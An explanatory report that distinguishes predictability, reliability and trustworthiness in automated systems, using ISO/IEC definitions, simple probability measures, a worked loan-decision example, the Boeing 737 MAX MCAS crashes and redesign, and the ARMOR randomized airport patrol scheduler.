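# Predictability, Reliability and Trustworthiness in Automated Systems: Three Properties and How They Come Apart

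## What predictability, reliability and trustworthiness mean

Engineers, regulators and users judge automated systems, from autopilots and loan-screening programs to chatbots and driverless cars, by their predictability, reliability and trustworthiness. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) defines an automated system as one that works without human intervention under specified conditions. The standard sets common AI terms for ISO and IEC, the two bodies that run the worldwide system of technical standards.

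People often use the three words interchangeably in everyday speech, but they describe different properties. A machine is predictable if an outsider can foresee what it will do, reliable if it does the same thing when given the same input again, and trustworthy if its owner has good grounds for confidence that it does what it should. A stopped clock is predictable, because anyone who has looked at it once can foresee what it will show, and reliable, because it always shows the same time. It is not trustworthy, because its owner has no good grounds for confidence that the time it shows is correct.

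### Predictability: who forecasts what

Predictability is how well a given observer, with given information, can forecast a given feature of a system's behaviour. A claim about predictability needs to specify all three, because the answer depends on each. For example, four lifts in an office building can be easy or hard to predict even when their behaviour is the same. A visitor who presses the button in the lobby has about a one in four chance of guessing which lift will come. The engineer who wrote the dispatching program, and can see every lift's position and every waiting call on a screen, can predict it nearly every time. Without that information, the visitor can still forecast with great confidence that some lift will open its doors within five minutes.

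The international definition does not specify these details. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint committee on AI, quotes standard 22989, which defines predictability as the property that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output". The committee adapted this wording from an earlier ISO/IEC report, where it concerned personal data and its processing. "Stakeholders" includes developers, customers and passers-by, who rarely know the same things, and the definition uses the word "reliable" even though reliability is a separate property. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a more formal treatment, does tie the forecast to measurable outcomes such as performance and safety.

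The simplest measure of predictability is forecast accuracy, the share of cases in which an observer correctly forecasts the machine's output before it runs. This score means little without a baseline. If a machine gives the same answer in 95 cases out of 100, an observer who always forecasts that answer scores 0.95 and may understand nothing about the other five.

An observer can also state probabilities, in which case calibration matters. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual frequency. When a well-calibrated observer is 80% confident in each of a set of claims, 80% of them turn out to be true. Such an observer may still foresee very little. For example, someone who says "50% heads" before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but cannot predict the next toss.

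### Reliability: consistency, and the engineers' other sense

Reliability here means how consistently a system gives the same result for the same input. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 adds a second condition in standard 22989, which defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". A program that refuses every loan application is perfectly consistent, but it is reliable in the committee's sense only if its owner intended that. Another clause of the standard appears to require correctness explicitly. *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), an ISO/IEC proposal for a further specification, paraphrases the clause to mean that a reliable system provides the required predictions, recommendations and decisions "consistently correctly".

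That mixture gives one number for two faults. A low score could come from a machine that gives the same wrong answer every time or from one that changes its answer from run to run, and the two faults need different repairs. The success rate, meaning the share of attempts in which the system does what its owner requires, is therefore best measured separately. A Princeton group that evaluates AI agents (systems that take a series of actions with tools or software to complete a task) also measures consistency separately from success.

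Engineers have another use for the word. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary numbered TS 5723, prints the two senses one after the other. Under cybersecurity stands the same phrase about consistent intended behaviour. Under systems, reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure" for a given time and under given conditions. The time may be in calendar time, operating cycles or distance, provided the unit is clear, and the conditions include stress, environment and maintenance. Expressed as a probability, this is engineering reliability: the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. If failures come at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of t hours without one is

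R(t) = e^(−λt)

A pump that fails once in 1,000 hours on average has a probability of e^(−0.1), or about 0.90, of running for 100 hours without a breakdown.

An assessment of reliability depends on what counts as a failure. The 2024 proposal concerns failure-free operation, which analysts would estimate from a system's failure logs, and ISO/IEC state there that such an assessment does not determine whether an AI output is factually correct, fair or safe. (The resulting specification, ISO's *Reliability assessment of AI systems*, is still a working draft.) A program that decides loan applications by tossing a coin could run for ten years without a crash, yet it would contradict itself on half of all repeated applications. Its reliability would be excellent if only crashes counted as failures, but it would fail on its first morning if every wrong decision counted.

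Consistency needs a measure of its own, and the simplest is the agreement probability: the chance that two runs on the same input give the same result. Suppose that on some input the machine gives result 1 with probability p₁, result 2 with probability p₂, and so on up to result k. Two independent runs both give result 1 with probability p₁ × p₁, both give result 2 with probability p₂ × p₂, and the chance that they agree on something is the sum:

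A = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

A machine that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has an agreement probability of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. This probability reaches 1 only when one answer is certain, and it falls to 1/k when k answers are equally likely.

In practice nobody knows the probabilities, so a tester estimates agreement by running the same input several times and calculating the share of pairs of runs that agree. Ten runs with seven grants and three refusals contain 45 pairs, of which 21 + 3 = 24 agree, so the estimate is 0.53. For a whole system, the tester averages over inputs from the conditions of use, the range of inputs and circumstances in which the system will operate. The tester must also decide in advance what counts as the same result. For example, two letters that refuse a loan in different words agree if the tester is comparing decisions rather than wording.

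### Trustworthiness: the machine, the evidence and the belief

Trustworthiness is the degree to which evidence justifies the owner's confidence that the machine does what it should. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it similarly, as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". TS 5723 uses nearly the same words, and an ISO/IEC note adds that verifiability includes measurability and demonstration by objective evidence. But expectations can be low or mistaken, so it is better to judge the machine against a stated requirement.

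The standards also use trustworthiness as an umbrella term. TS 5723 lists fifteen characteristics as examples, including safety, privacy, usability and reliability, and standard 22989 puts its clause on predictability under the trustworthiness heading. This broad usage suits a checklist but is less helpful to an owner who wants to know how much confidence the evidence supports.

People who call a machine trustworthy may mean that it meets its requirement, that evidence shows it does, or that people believe it does. One of these can easily be true without another. A new smoke alarm may work perfectly before anyone has tested it. Another alarm may have many test certificates even though the householder thinks it is faulty, and a householder may trust an alarm whose battery is dead. In this report, trustworthiness depends only on the evidence, such as the test certificates.

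Evidence can also show that a system meets its specification without showing that it suits its intended use. The standards call the first check verification, which confirms that a product fulfils its specified requirements, and the second validation, which confirms that it fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use. A loan program can pass verification and still fail validation if the people who wrote its specification forgot about self-employed applicants.

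A measure of trustworthiness has to combine a requirement with evidence that the machine meets it. Suppose an owner requires a success rate of at least 95% and checks n decisions on inputs drawn at random from the conditions of use. If the true rate were 95%, the probability of n right decisions in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, and it would be lower for any worse machine. At n = 59 this probability is just below 0.05. An owner who has seen 59 right decisions out of 59 can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the machine meets the requirement, meaning that a machine that fell short would pass such a test less than one time in 20. Ten right decisions out of ten are much weaker evidence, since a machine with a success rate of only 75% would achieve that about one time in 18. The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent and that the inputs really do come from the conditions of use.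 The second assumption is often the weakest part of the case.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and it may be higher or lower than the evidence justifies. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, observes that people often confuse the machine's measurable trustworthiness with the user's trust, and that some papers treat trustworthiness as only a subjective judgment. Of the seven attributes he lists, five belong to the machine, including freedom from error and understandability, and two belong to the user, namely familiarity with the machine and dependence on it.

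Much of the later work builds on *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review in the journal *Human Factors*. It plots the user's trust against the automation's capability. On the diagonal of the graph, trust matches capability. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which can lead people to misuse a machine, and below it is distrust, which can lead them to leave a good machine idle. The review's examples of overtrust include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. As an example of distrust, the review cites paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

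People's trust in a machine can fail to match its trustworthiness for reasons that have little to do with the machine. Lee and See describe research in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms. Gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this effect. Bonnie Muir had argued that trust in machines grows in stages, as trust between people is supposed to: the user first finds the machine predictable, then dependable, and finally has faith in it. When she and Neville Moray tested her ideas in 1996 on operators of a simulated process plant, they found the reverse order, with faith mattering early. The operators had a written description of what the automation was for, and they began with a good deal of faith in it. Any sign of incompetence then lowered their trust, even one that made no difference to the plant's overall performance.

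Lee and See label the graph's horizontal axis "Automation capability (trustworthiness)", which awkwardly combines the machine's quality and the evidence for that quality in a single measure. A user who trusts a good machine on a hunch sits on the diagonal, where trust matches capability, and so does a user who has tested it for a year, though only the second has grounds for that trust. (Lee and See call this match "calibration", a different sense from the statistical one above.) Grounds for trust can also differ in kind. Heather Roff and David Danks, writing about autonomous weapons, distinguish trust based on a record of behaviour from trust based on an understanding of why the other party acts as it does.

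### Three machines and a hundred loan applications

A lender has 100 loan applications. Under its own policy, it should grant 70 and refuse 30. Three machines could decide them. Machine A refuses every application. Machine B always makes the right decision, using a rule its maker has not disclosed. Machine C tosses a fair coin for each application.

The observer is an outsider who can read the applications and has to forecast the decision on each one. She knows how A and C work. She knows only that B grants 70 of the 100, and she sees nothing in the files that indicates which ones.

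| | Machine A: refuses all | Machine B: undisclosed rule | Machine C: coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement probability | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Outsider's best forecast accuracy | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Right decisions out of 100 | 30 | 100 | about 50 |
| Owner's grounds for confidence in the decisions | None: the method ensures 70 errors | None until somebody gathers evidence | None: the method ensures about 50 errors |

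Machine A gets the highest possible scores for predictability and reliability, but it makes more mistakes than deciding by coin toss would. An evaluation of only those two properties would rank it first.

For Machine B, the outsider does best by forecasting "grant" every time, which is right for 70 of the 100 decisions. Forecasting "grant" for a random 70% of the files and "refuse" for the rest would be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A loan officer who knows the lender's policy, and has learned that B follows it, can forecast all 100 decisions by applying the policy to each file. B is therefore fairly unpredictable to the outsider but perfectly predictable to the loan officer, so a claim that B is unpredictable must specify for whom.

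The figure of 0.58 can also mislead because a careless tester would get it for B by putting the shares of grants and refusals across all 100 files into the agreement formula. Those files are different inputs, and there is good reason for B to treat them differently. B decides the same file the same way each time, so its agreement probability is 1.

On the day of delivery, B is perfect, but its owner has only the seller's word for this and so has no justified confidence in the machine. The owner can gain that confidence without any change to B. An expert could independently decide a random sample of new applications, and the owner could compare the results with B's. If 59 out of 59 matched, that would support the claim of a 95% success rate. The maker could also disclose the rule, and the owner could then check it directly against the policy.

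Machine C can be expected to make 50 right decisions, half of the 70 plus half of the 30. Someone who cannot see the coin cannot forecast a single decision with better than even odds. She can, however, forecast that C will grant between 40 and 60 of the 100 applications, and by the binomial distribution she has about a 96% chance of being right. C is therefore predictable in its totals but not in its individual decisions, which are a different feature of its behaviour.

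### What one property implies about another

A few links between the properties hold for any machine. If an observer who knows only the input always forecasts the output correctly, the machine must be consistent. The forecast depends only on the input, so it is the same each time that input recurs, and a different output would make it wrong. Each input therefore has exactly one possible output, and the agreement probability is 1.

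The condition that the observer knows *only* the input is essential. Computers usually generate their coin tosses from a seed, a starting number that fixes the whole sequence. An observer who could read the seed could forecast every decision of Machine C, yet C would still give a different answer on half of all repeated applications. If the seed counts as part of the input, C is perfectly consistent, because a tester who repeats the input also repeats the seed. That definition is legitimate and helps a programmer looking for a fault, but it makes no difference to an applicant who submits the same application again and gets a different answer.

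A machine can be consistent without being predictable. Machine B is wholly consistent, yet the outsider is wrong about 30 of its decisions in 100. Consistency makes a correct forecast possible in principle for someone who already has the right information.

For machines that involve chance there is a ceiling on forecasts. Take an observer who cannot see the random draw and who forecasts result 1 with probability q₁, result 2 with probability q₂, and so on. The forecast and the draw are independent, so the chance of a match is

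q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₖpₖ

On any given input, the observer's chance of being right is a weighted average of the machine's output probabilities, so it cannot exceed the probability of the most likely output. She reaches that maximum by always predicting that output.

The agreement probability A turns out to be the same sum with the observer's probabilities set equal to the machine's. It is the score of an observer who forecasts by running a second copy of the machine. Hence A can never exceed the ceiling. The ceiling in turn can never exceed the square root of A, because the square of the largest probability is one of the terms that make up A. In symbols:

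A ≤ best possible forecast accuracy ≤ √A

For the machine that splits its answers 90 to 10, A is 0.82, the square root is about 0.91, and the ceiling is 0.90. A tester who has measured only consistency can therefore put an upper limit on predictability. If two runs agree 49% of the time, an observer who cannot see the draw can forecast the output at most 70% of the time, however much she knows about the design.

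Neither property implies that the machine is right, as Machine A shows. A machine that is always right must be consistent if each input has exactly one right output, because it has to give that output every time. When an input has several right outputs, as with a polite letter or a route across town, a machine can vary from run to run without ever being wrong.

A machine can be trustworthy even if its owner cannot predict any of its decisions. B's owner can build justified confidence by comparing its decisions with the policy after they are made. Consistency reduces the number of checks needed. As long as nobody alters a consistent machine, one run shows how it will decide that application every time, whereas one right decision from Machine C gives no information about its next decision on the same application.

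## The Boeing 737 MAX: consistent software that pilots could not predict

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a sensor gave a false reading, and flight-control software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. MCAS followed fixed rules and was highly consistent, but the pilots could not foresee what it would do. The evidence also did not justify the confidence that Boeing and its regulator placed in it.

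### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. In a few unusual manoeuvres, such as an approach to a stall, this made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. To correct the lightness, Boeing added software that tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tended downwards and the pilot had to pull harder.

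The US regulator, the FAA (2020), and the US accident investigators, the NTSB, in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, both describe the original logic:

1. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted. It read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors, which are vanes on opposite sides of the fuselage.
2. When the reading passed a threshold that depended on speed, MCAS tilted the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. The movement could reach 2.5 degrees at low speed and was smaller at high speed, where the stabiliser has more effect.
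3. When the reading fell again, MCAS returned the stabiliser to its original position.
4. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switch on the control wheel, which also moves the stabiliser, MCAS stopped. Releasing the switch reset it. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS began a new nose-down command.

A full command took a little over nine seconds. If a sensor was stuck on a high reading, step 3 never happened, and each correction by the pilot led to another command five seconds later. MCAS also did not adjust for the stabiliser's current position, so several commands could add up to more than the pilots could counter by pulling on the column. The pilots could stop the repeated commands with two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, but they then had to trim by hand with a wheel.

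### Three flights with a false reading

A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air aircraft's replacement left sensor, and nobody detected the error. The sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. On the flight before the crash, a different crew countered several MCAS commands before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain moved the switches to cutout, then back to normal, and the problem returned almost at once. He moved them to cutout again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

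The next flight was Lion Air 610, from Jakarta, on 29 October 2018. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed back up, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes, according to the NTSB, which drew on the Indonesian preliminary report. The crew countered every command, but the last few only partly. The aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, as Molloy (2019) recounts in *Lion Air Flight 610*, and all 189 people on board died.

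Ethiopian Airlines 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Just after take-off its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The autopilot engaged on the third attempt but disconnected after 32 seconds. The crew then flew by hand, and MCAS became active as soon as the flaps had retracted. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) lists four MCAS commands. In the table, times are in UTC and a lower stabiliser setting means more nose-down; the setting at take-off was 5.6 units.

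| MCAS command | Start | Time since the pilot's last trim input | Duration | Stabiliser setting (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 05:40:00 | Not applicable | 9 s | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| Second | 05:40:22 | About 5 s | About 7 s, until the captain's trimming stopped it | Began at 2.3; back at 2.3 after the captain trimmed |
| Third | 05:40:43 | About 5 s | No movement, because the motor was cut out | 2.3 |
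| Fourth | 05:43:21 | About 5 s | About 5 s | 2.3 to 1 |

After the second command, the first officer suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. The switches stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser far nose-down. For the next two and a half minutes the crew pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds, while the speed rose above the aircraft's limit of 340 knots. The first officer tried to trim by hand and said it was not working. The crew then reconnected the motor and made two brief nose-up inputs. The fourth command followed five seconds later, and the recorders stopped 23 seconds after that. All 157 people on board died.

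### The evidence that MCAS was consistent

These recordings match the rules closely. The first command on the Ethiopian flight moved the stabiliser 2.5 units in 9 seconds, or about 0.28 units per second. The fourth moved it 1.3 units in 5 seconds, or about 0.26 units per second. If a unit is one degree, both rates are within rounding error of the specified 0.27 degrees per second. The fourth command was smaller, as expected under the rules, because the aircraft was flying about 100 knots faster. The five-second wait recurred on both airlines' aircraft.

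The flights were not a controlled test, because MCAS never received exactly the same inputs twice. The sensor errors of 20 and 59 degrees had the same effect because both put the reading above the threshold, but the relevant inputs also include speed, flap position and the pilot's use of the trim switch. Nothing in the recordings suggests that MCAS would have acted differently on repeated runs with all of these held constant, so its agreement probability was probably very close to 1.

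### What the pilots could not foresee

An engineer who knew MCAS's rules and could see the sensor reading and the trim switch could have predicted the start of each repeated command to within a second or two. The Lion Air pilots could not, because they did not know that MCAS existed. Indonesian investigators told the victims' families that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training had made it harder for crews to respond (The Jakarta Post, *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash*, 2019). Human-factors specialists use the term "automation surprise" for cases where a machine behaves in a way its operators did not expect.

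The same fault caused other symptoms that made it harder to work out what was happening. A false angle-of-attack reading also corrupts the airspeed and altitude displays on that side and sets off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall. On all three flights, the stick shaker was running and the instruments disagreed before MCAS first acted. An "AOA DISAGREE" alert would have indicated a sensor problem, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

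Boeing also had to predict how pilots would respond. Its safety assessment assumed that crews would readily recognise a false MCAS command, trim against it immediately, and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement was continuous. According to the Indonesian investigators, Boeing expected crews to deal with a malfunction correctly within three seconds, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). But MCAS stopped moving the stabiliser whenever a pilot trimmed, then started again, so the movement looked less like the continuous runaway that Boeing expected crews to recognise.

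Boeing checked its assumptions in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. It did not simulate the failed sensor, so the test pilots did not have to deal with the stick shaker or conflicting instrument readings. The Indonesian investigators found that Boeing also did not consider repeated activation. The NTSB concluded that the three real crews all responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

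The Ethiopian crew had more information than the Lion Air crews. In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and Boeing sent operators a description of MCAS. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that pilots got written instructions but no formal training. The instructions may have helped, since the crew used the cutout switches within about 40 seconds of the first MCAS command. But the instructions did not give the crew a way to trim the aircraft by hand at high speed. It is also unclear whether the pilots expected MCAS to activate again when they reconnected the motor.

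### Why confidence in MCAS was not justified

MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. Bird strikes, damage on the ground and faulty repairs can make a sensor give false readings, and the flight computers could not detect that a plausible signal was false. On both accident flights, comparing the two sensors would have revealed the fault before MCAS moved the stabilizer.

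Boeing also gave MCAS more authority during development. MCAS originally addressed a problem at high angles of attack and moderate speeds. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where the software has to move the stabiliser further to have the same effect. After a revision in March 2016, pilots re-evaluated the hazard of a false activation in a simulator, and Boeing kept its classification as "major". This class covers failures that reduce control or increase the crew's workload, and it ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

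The classification determined how strict the safety requirements were for every system that supported MCAS. It depended on the assumption that pilots would respond promptly. If they did not, a false activation could destroy the aircraft, and the requirements were too weak. Repeating the simulator tests would not have revealed this, because the tests left out the alarms and repeated commands that crews would face in service.

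Oversight did not correct the error. The Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had not submitted required documents and that the FAA had not adequately supervised the design. The majority staff of a US congressional committee was harsher, blaming faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

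Even after the first crash, the FAA was more confident than the evidence justified. It concluded from the earlier Lion Air flight, whose crew had used the cutout switches and landed safely, that an average crew with no prior awareness could deal with the failure. But two crews had faced that fault in that aircraft, and one of them had crashed. The FAA ordered the revised procedure and told Boeing to address the software, but the 737 MAX kept flying until three days after the Ethiopian crash.

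### Did the software work as designed?

The MCAS software largely worked as designed. The computers read the sensor, applied the rules and moved the stabiliser by the specified amount. An engineer who counted only software faults would have recorded no failures on either flight. However, a separate cockpit feature, the AOA DISAGREE alert, did not work on every 737 MAX as Boeing had intended.

The phrase leaves out whether the design suited its use. In the terms of the ISO standards, MCAS could pass verification and still fail validation. It was meant to act at a high angle of attack but was specified to act on a high reading, which can differ from the actual angle when a sensor fails. Boeing's documents call a false activation "uncommanded". The NTSB prefers "unintended", which is more accurate because the software did command the movement.

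Saying that MCAS "worked as designed" also treats the crew as outside the design, although Boeing's safety case relied on them to stop a false activation. Investigators disagree about how well the Ethiopian crew did this. The French investigators' summary, BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, lists inappropriate crew actions alongside the damaged sensor and MCAS. The NTSB argued in comments quoted by Aviation Week that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the Ethiopian investigators gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS, set off by the false sensor reading.

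The NTSB may be right that recovery was possible, but to justify its confidence, Boeing needed evidence that ordinary crews *would* respond correctly amid several alarms. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would do so, but they show that Boeing could not take a prompt response for granted, since even the crew that landed safely went through several commands before using the cutout switches.

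### What the redesign changed

The FAA cleared a redesigned 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares the two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. On the accident flights, the sensors differed by 20 and 59 degrees, far above that limit. This change improved trustworthiness because a single false reading no longer invalidates the safety case. MCAS can still rely on a single sensor if the computers detect an electrical fault in the other. The FAA considers a second failure on the same flight extremely improbable.

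MCAS can also now give only one nose-down command each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold. A pilot can interrupt the command with the trim switch, and MCAS may then finish it, but releasing the switch no longer starts a new one. This change made MCAS more predictable for pilots, who can expect no more than 2.5 degrees of movement in total until the angle falls again. It also made MCAS more trustworthy by ending the cycle that overwhelmed the Lion Air crew.

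A further limit disables MCAS before the stabiliser moves so far that pilots could not hold the aircraft level with the column alone. This again makes the system more trustworthy, because safety no longer depends on how quickly a crew reaches for a switch. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* stresses how little Boeing had to change in MCAS to make a false activation harmless.

Only one of the main changes addressed reliability in the sense of consistency. Each flight computer now checks the other's stabiliser commands and can block them if the two disagree for a total of one second. This guards against a fault inside a computer, such as a failed chip, that could produce a wrong command from correct inputs. Neither accident involved such a fault, but engineers found the possibility when they reviewed the whole system afterwards.

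The new alerts, procedures and training made the aircraft more predictable for pilots. The AOA DISAGREE alert now works on every 737 MAX, and Boeing added or revised eight checklists. The runaway stabiliser checklist now covers movement that is inappropriate for the flight conditions as well as continuous movement. US airline pilots must complete special training, which includes MCAS, before they fly the aircraft.

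Better testing also gave airlines and regulators stronger grounds for confidence. The FAA reports more than 60,000 hours of work on its review, but that figure only measures effort, and what the tests covered matters more. Boeing and the FAA examined the effects of a falsely high sensor reading, and their simulator evaluations included two-person airline crews chosen to represent the range of pilots who would fly the aircraft.

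## Airport patrols and random number generators: unpredictable by design

The 737 MAX pilots needed to predict what MCAS would do and could not. A security patrol has the opposite requirement, because a would-be attacker should not be able to predict where it will be. Designers also deliberately make the software that generates encryption keys unpredictable to attackers. The owner of either system can still have good grounds for confidence in it.

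### How ARMOR scheduled police patrols

Los Angeles International Airport has too many roads and terminals for its police to watch all at once. According to Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, the police used to keep one checkpoint on one inbound road for a whole day, then move it to the next road in a fixed, repeating sequence. Anyone who wrote down the sequence could predict where the checkpoint would be on any later date.

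In August 2007 the airport police began using ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), a program from the University of Southern California that chose the roads at random. From November a second version assigned dog teams to terminals. Its designers, Pita, Jain and colleagues, note in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (2008) that people are bad at inventing random schedules and tend to fall into patterns.

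ARMOR treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. The police commit to probabilities. An attacker who watches for long enough can learn these probabilities, but he cannot learn in advance where the police will be on a particular day. He then picks the target that offers him the highest average gain. If the police guard a target with probability c, Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, give that average as

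c × (his gain if the target is guarded) + (1 − c) × (his gain if it is not)

The police have a similar formula with their own values. The solution of the game is the set of probabilities that gives the police the best average result once the attacker has made his best choice. ARMOR finds and uses these probabilities in four steps:

1. Airport security experts put values on the possible outcomes at each target. The values reflect the number of lives at risk, which changes with passenger numbers during the day.
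2. The police list the types of attacker they expect, such as amateurs and well-financed groups, and estimate how likely each is.
3. The program calculates the best probability for every possible combination of patrols. The largest game had 784 ways to place the dog teams and eight options for each type of attacker: seven terminals or no attack.
4. The program draws one combination at random, using those probabilities, and proposes it as the schedule. Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint, and the program warns them if this conflicts strongly with the calculated probabilities.

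Pita and colleagues illustrate the result with two checkpoints and three roads. Roads A and B lead to valuable targets, but road C does not. A likely solution puts the checkpoints on A and B 70% of the time, on A and C 15% of the time, and on B and C 15% of the time. Road C therefore has a checkpoint 30% of the time, so an attacker cannot count on finding it open.

### Two targets and one patrol

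A smaller game shows where such probabilities come from. One patrol has to protect two targets. An attack is worth 5 to the attacker at the first target and 3 at the second if the patrol is elsewhere, and nothing if the patrol is there. The defender wants to keep the attacker's gain as low as possible. If the patrol guards the first target with probability c, the attacker's average gains are

First target: 5(1 − c)

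Second target: 3c

He knows c and attacks whichever target offers more.

| Patrol strategy | Attacker's average gain at first target | Attacker's average gain at second target | Outsider's best forecast accuracy | Agreement probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard the first target | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss an even coin | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guard the first target 5/8 of the time | 1.875 | 1.875 | 0.625 | 0.53 |

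The fixed patrol lets the attacker gain 3, and the coin toss lets him gain 2.5. The defender does best when the attacker expects the same gain from either target, which happens when 5(1 − c) = 3c, or c = 5/8. The attacker then gains 1.875 on average wherever he strikes. A lower c would give him more at the first target, and a higher c would give him more at the second, so no other probability does better.

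An outsider who knows the best mix can correctly predict the patrol's position at most 62.5% of the time, and the agreement probability is about 0.53. The patrol is therefore hard to predict and not at all consistent, but its owner can be confident in it because a proof shows that no other mix protects the targets better.

The best mix is easier to predict than a coin toss, which leaves the more valuable target unguarded too often. An owner who tried only to make the patrol as unpredictable as possible would choose the coin toss and give the attacker an extra 0.625.

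Publishing the probabilities would not hurt the defender here, because the attacker averages 1.875 even if he knows them. ARMOR's designers took a similar view. Local television and newspapers covered the program, and Taylor and colleagues argue that knowing about ARMOR does not make it less effective, because the program already assumes an attacker who has studied the patrols.

The draw itself has to stay secret, however. Suppose an informer tells the attacker each morning where the patrol will be. He always strikes the other target, and his average gain is

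(5/8 × 3) + (3/8 × 5) = 3.75

That is more than the 3 he would gain against a patrol that never moved. The police dispatcher has the same information as the informer, so she can predict the patrol's position with certainty, which she needs to do to send the officers there.

The proof also depends on the values being right. If an attack on the second target is really worth 4, the 5/8 mix lets the attacker gain 2.5, while the best mix for the true values would limit him to about 2.22.

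### What the evaluations of ARMOR found

The two-target proof does not fully apply to ARMOR's real schedules. It assumes that the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, so an attacker who chooses badly can only help the defender. Pita and colleagues did not assume this at the airport, where an attacker might welcome the publicity even if the police caught him. An attacker who does not act as the model predicts could therefore leave the police worse off than they expected.

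Several of ARMOR's designers have questioned whether attackers behave as the model assumes. In *Effective solutions for real world Stackelberg games* (2009), they point out that the standard algorithms rely on the attacker playing optimally, which human attackers may not do. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) suggests that a game with simultaneous moves may better describe situations in which the attacker cannot observe the patrols first.

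Taylor and colleagues, who include several of ARMOR's developers, accept that proofs of optimality may be largely irrelevant to whether a security system works in practice. Their review therefore brings together other kinds of evidence.

Some of the evidence comes from calculations inside the model. Three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule scored better than six teams that chose terminals with equal probability. On one Friday, the three teams scored 1.37 and the six scored −1.47. These scores depend on the accuracy of the experts' values, so the researchers also multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The schedules for one and three checkpoints stayed the same, and the schedule for two changed slightly. This suggests that errors of this kind have little effect on the schedule, though Taylor and colleagues concede that other changes to the values could change it a great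 deal.

Laboratory experiments tested the assumptions about behaviour. Volunteers played a game in which pirates guarded treasure, and their pay depended on how well they chose where to attack. The researchers varied how much of the pirates' strategy the volunteers could see, from nothing to everything. ARMOR's method did better than equal probabilities in every condition. Strategies designed to exploit human weaknesses did better still against some players. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) likewise reports that modelling attackers' limited rationality improved the defenders' results. The volunteers may have planned less carefully than terrorists would.

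The evidence from the airport itself is harder to interpret. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints, including 16 handguns and four rifles in one vehicle. Perrault and colleagues report that the police seized significantly more guns and drugs after they started using the program. But the airport had also increased its security budget, and the police had begun running several checkpoints a day and moving them between shifts. Any of these changes could have increased seizures. Nobody knows how many weapons passed the checkpoints, and an attacker deterred by the patrols would leave no record.

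The researchers could test the method better on the Los Angeles subway, because fare evasion is common and they could count it. The first game-based schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept pulling officers away from their assigned positions. The researchers rebuilt the model to allow for interruptions and compared its schedules with the usual patrols over 21 days in 2013. Officers following the new schedules caught significantly more fare evaders. This is good evidence that the method can work against ordinary offenders, but much weaker evidence that it can work against terrorists, who are rare and have different motives.

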